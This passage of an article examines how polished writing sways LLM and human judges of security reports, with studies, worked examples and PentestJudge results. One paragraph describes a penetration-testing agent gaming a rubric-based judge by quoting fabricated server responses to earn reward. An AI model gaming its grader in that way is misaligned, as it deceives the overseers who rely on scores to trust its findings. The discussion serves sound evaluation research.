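The November scan is a closer comparison, though it covered source code rather than a running system. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted some of the 36 as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

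Of the 45 findings reported as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five were actually vulnerabilities. Stenberg complains that these reports, like AI-written reports in general, are too long even when the issue is simple. If all the findings are equally long and professional, readers can't use style to pick out the five vulnerabilities.

Expert review before submission may help more than style does. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the security company Aisle with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, and praises the skilled people who backed up its AI tools. He doesn't say how many candidate findings those people discarded. Expert involvement doesn't guarantee that findings will be confirmed, though. According to his newsletter *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's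 code and produced 22 issues. The project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by then.

The curl team checked the reports and rejected most of them, so none of this shows that polished writing misled them. Their experience supports the first two premises, but testing the third requires experiments that vary the writing and keep the content the same.

### How style affects LLM judges

LLM judges have had a reputation for bias since 2023, when Zheng and colleagues described how judges of chatbot answers favored answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. The same team's benchmark made LLM judges popular, because GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

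Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. One test used pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Another compared short answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other:

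| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean that the judge chose the formatted answer 88% of the time. The bias towards length was smaller for most judges, and two slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it in at least 88% of cases.

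Newer judges seem to be less biased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, two from 2024, and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To test for bias, they padded answers, added fake citations, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or rewrote answers in an emotional tone.

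Each of the eight typed decision models showed bias in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased, and swapping the two answers hardly affected them, but both kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts. Every judge was instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers, so instructions alone don't remove these biases.

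In the tests of tone and padding, both original answers were correct, and one counted as better only because it was clearer and more coherent. These tests show that irrelevant changes can reverse a judge's verdict on which answer is clearer, but they don't measure how often a judge prefers a polished false finding to a plain true one.

There is also some evidence that evaluators do not generally prefer longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), an LLM judge graded technical answers, and the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but did not score higher for it. Technical content may leave a judge less room to reward padding, and the same might be true of penetration test reports.

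### Security reports with the reasons removed

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) comes closer to the question, though it covers a different kind of security report. Analysts at a security operations centre monitor a company's systems for signs of attack and write reports explaining whether an alert was serious. The researchers took good reports of this kind and damaged them in four ways. In 12 of the 44 damaged reports, they kept the confident conclusion but removed the reasons for it. The other 32 lacked checks of alternative explanations, information about the site, or practical next steps.

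The study compared two grading methods, both using a checklist based on interviews with 15 practitioners. In the simple method, an LLM receives the report and a checklist item and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The multi-step method, MESSALA, also has an LLM turn each item into specific points to look for in that report. For instance, if the report attributes an alert to maintenance work, the LLM looks for the type of work and checks whether its timing fits. MESSALA then combines the simple method's rating with the rating from this detailed check.

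| | Clearly noticed | Partly noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSALA | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Simple method | 16 | 15 | 13 |

MESSALA at least partly detected the defect in 10 of the 12 reports that were missing reasons. Okada and colleagues don't give this count for the simple method, but they say it did worse on every type of defect, so it must have detected fewer than 10. In one case, the simple method praised a report for mentioning the devices' roles and known vulnerabilities, although the report never explained what had caused the alert.

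The simple method's main fault was its tendency to rate everything too highly. On 755 ratings of undamaged reports, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores, almost the same as MESSALA's 0.64. But the high ratings made its typical error larger, at 1.27 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.88 for MESSALA. A method with this fault can rank reports fairly well and still approve a bad one.

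However, Okada and colleagues did not report how often each method complained about missing reasons in reports that had them. A grader that called every explanation inadequate would have noticed all 12 defects. False complaints are a real concern because one expert said that MESSALA sometimes made too much of minor issues. The researchers themselves also judged whether their method had noticed each defect.

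### Human readers

Human readers have some of the same preferences, though these experiments didn't use security reports. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken conversations, the measured bias towards longer responses was 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for LLM judges. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs that differed only in formatting. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five LLM judges. The gap is large, but two readers and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

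A security expert with time to think may well be harder to impress with polished writing than the readers in these experiments, but an expert who is tired and has forty reports to read might not be.

In the study by Okada and colleagues, three experts also rated the feedback from the two grading methods, the simple method and MESSALA. They gave the simple method's feedback 2.67 out of 5 for concreteness, while an LLM judge gave it 4.03, though the comparison is rough because the experts saw only some of the reports. But the experts rated the same feedback as slightly more accurate than MESSALA's, 4.00 against 3.67, because it was superficial and contained few errors. Evaluators who ask only about accuracy can therefore reward vagueness, since a vague finding makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

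### Clear writing is part of the job

A defender of Report A could reply that rewarding good writing isn't a bias. The owner buys a report to get vulnerabilities repaired, and a developer who doesn't understand a finding won't repair it. One practitioner whom Okada and colleagues interviewed called readability "critical", and others wanted a clear conclusion and a list of priorities. If B's finding contains only the advice "Use parameterised queries", a developer who has never heard of them may leave the SQL injection open.

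This is a good reason to grade the writing, but not to let it raise the score for correctness. Clear writing makes true findings more useful, but it can also make false ones take longer to dismiss. ITPro quotes Stenberg's remark from January 2024 that better-looking reports take longer "to research and eventually discard". If one of A's false findings comes with a convincing explanation, the developer may spend an afternoon on it instead of ten minutes.

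A polished report can also be unclear. Stenberg describes AI-written reports that run to hundreds of lines and repeat their explanations several times. He says a good report starts with a person explaining the problem in one short paragraph. A judge that prefers longer text would reward the length that makes these AI-written reports hard to use.

Poor writing is also usually easier to fix than a false claim. The owner can ask B's tester to explain four terse findings, but rewriting can't make A's three false findings true. Follow-up questions can also reveal that the person who submitted a report doesn't understand it. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that some reporters didn't understand his questions, so they passed them to an AI and pasted in its overlong answers.

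### A test of the evaluator

To measure how much polish affects their own judgement, or an LLM judge's, evaluators need a set of findings that experts have already confirmed or rejected, ideally in equal numbers. The rejected findings should be real mistakes by agents, since deliberately invented ones may be too easy to spot.

One person then writes a polished and a plain version of every finding, with the same claims and evidence. A second person checks that the claims and evidence match, because adding a server response to the polished version, for example, would improve its evidence as well as its prose. With 20 true and 20 false findings, this gives 80 texts. The judge rates each text for correctness, and no human judge should see both versions of the same finding.

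Suppose the average ratings out of 10 are:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| True finding | 8 | 5 |
| False finding | 6 | 3 |

The effect of each factor is the difference between two averages:

effect of truth = (8 + 5) ÷ 2 − (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2

effect of polish = (8 + 6) ÷ 2 − (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3

This judge can tell true findings from false ones, but polish moves its ratings more than truth does. As a result, it rates a polished false finding (6) above a plain true one (5). That is no coincidence, because the terms cancel to give:

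effect of polish − effect of truth = rating of polished false findings − rating of plain true findings

So whenever polish has the larger effect, the judge will on average prefer the polished false findings.

Judges that give yes-or-no verdicts need a correction for chance, since a judge may change its mind when it sees the same text twice. Lukassen and colleagues handle this by sending the original text again and subtracting:

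excess = share of verdicts that change with the altered text − share that change on repetition

Suppose a judge changes 12 of 40 verdicts when the writing style changes, and 4 of 40 when it judges the same text again. The excess is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for this excess lies above 5 points. Here the interval runs from roughly 3 to 37 points, so even this large effect would narrowly miss the threshold with 40 findings. A few hundred findings would be better.

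If most of the polished findings in a test set are true, a judge that only favours polish will seem accurate. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar effect in judges that choose between answers to questions about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised this share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% in the first case and 50% in the second.

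### Removing the style before grading

One remedy is to extract the claims from a report before anyone grades it, so that the judge sees the location, attack, evidence, cause, severity rating and fix without the surrounding prose. An evaluator can also have an LLM rewrite both reports in the same plain template, with the same word limit. The LLM could drop a detail that proves the finding or correct an impossible attack step without flagging it, so someone should compare a few rewritten findings with the originals.

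Suppose the judge from the test above reads A and B without touching the shop. After the experts' checks, A has 8 true and 3 false findings, leaving out the duplicate, and B has 4 true and 1 false. If A counts as polished and B as plain, the average ratings are:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| As written | (8 × 8 + 3 × 6) ÷ 11 = 7.5 | (4 × 5 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 4.6 |
| Both in plain prose | (8 × 5 + 3 × 3) ÷ 11 = 4.5 | 4.6 |

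A's lead of nearly three points disappears, and B comes out very slightly ahead, as it should given its higher precision. In practice, rewriting reports into a template would probably remove only part of the effect. It also wouldn't expose invented evidence, because a made-up server response looks just as real in a template.

Better instructions help somewhat. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to about 70%. Human preferences can also favour polish, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgments.

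Evaluators should score the writing separately, and only for findings that turn out to be true. Report A might get 9 out of 10 for writing and Report B 5. The owner then learns that B needs better explanations, and A's polished writing doesn't hide its false findings or the two critical vulnerabilities it missed.

### Rubrics and PentestJudge

A rubric has judges answer specific questions instead of giving a general impression. A judge asked whether the evidence is convincing may reward confident prose, but has much less room to do so when asked whether the finding quotes a response that contains another customer's order.

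*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the actions of a penetration testing agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and attacked a practice network of five Windows machines. Experts divided the goals of a good test into smaller and smaller requirements until each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent had left a certain machine alone. The questions covered reaching the objectives, operational security (such as staying unnoticed), and thoroughness. An LLM judge then searched the agent's log for the answer to each one.

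The researchers used 13 models as judges, and ran each of them five times on three logs. These are four of the results, with a judge that answers at random for comparison:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | F1 on operational security | Cost per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 0.83 | 0.50 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.88 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | $1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73% | 0.72 | 0.06 | $0.16 |
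| Random answers | – | 0.49 | – | – |

The best judge disagreed with the experts on about 15% of the requirements and was much weaker than GPT-4.1 on operational security. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's overall F1 is higher than its score in any of the three groups (the best was 0.56). Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the model may not be as good value as it looks. All of these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

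Some errors came from questions that seemed clear to the experts. One requirement prohibited "brute-forcing" credentials, meaning trying many passwords on a live login. Some judges also applied it to cracking stolen password data offline, which the requirement allowed. Other judges invented extra requirements, and weaker ones said something had never happened after reading only a few of the agent's actions, which averaged 138 per test. More precise wording fixed several of these problems. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote would help little, because its answers were fairly consistent between runs.

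The level of agreement may be inflated, because the experts who graded the logs also helped write the rubric. The sample is also small, with only three logs from one network.

PentestJudge mostly avoids being swayed by polished writing because it reads commands and their output, which contain little prose. But it grades the agent's behavior, and nobody has shown that its scores would apply to written reports. The study of security operations reports suggests caution, since its simple method also had a checklist and still missed 13 of the 44 defects. Making the questions specific to each report seems to matter as much as having a checklist.

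A fixed rubric may also become less reliable once developers train agents to score well on it. Caldwell and colleagues propose using the judge's answers as a training reward, but note that models can often exploit LLM judges. An agent that earned points for every quoted server response would have a reason to quote more of them, real or not. Checking the quotations against an independent log would limit this.

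### Checking a sample by hand

An expert should check a sample of the findings on the target itself, whatever automatic method is used. Suppose an LLM judge approves 160 of the 200 findings from a large test. The expert picks 40 of the approved findings at random and finds that 6 are false. That is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%, so the approved findings probably include between 11 and 47 false ones. The expert should also sample the 40 rejected findings, because a judge that favours polish will tend to reject true findings that are badly written.

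For the invented shop, testing only a sample of the findings would save too little time to justify the risk of missing false ones. If the evaluators tested four of A's 11 findings, they would have a 21% chance of missing all three false ones. If they tested two of B's five, they would have a 60% chance of missing the only false one. Testing all 16 findings would take eight working days, at half a day each. If the owner can't afford that, the evaluators should start with B's two critical findings, where wrongly accepting or rejecting a finding would do the most harm.
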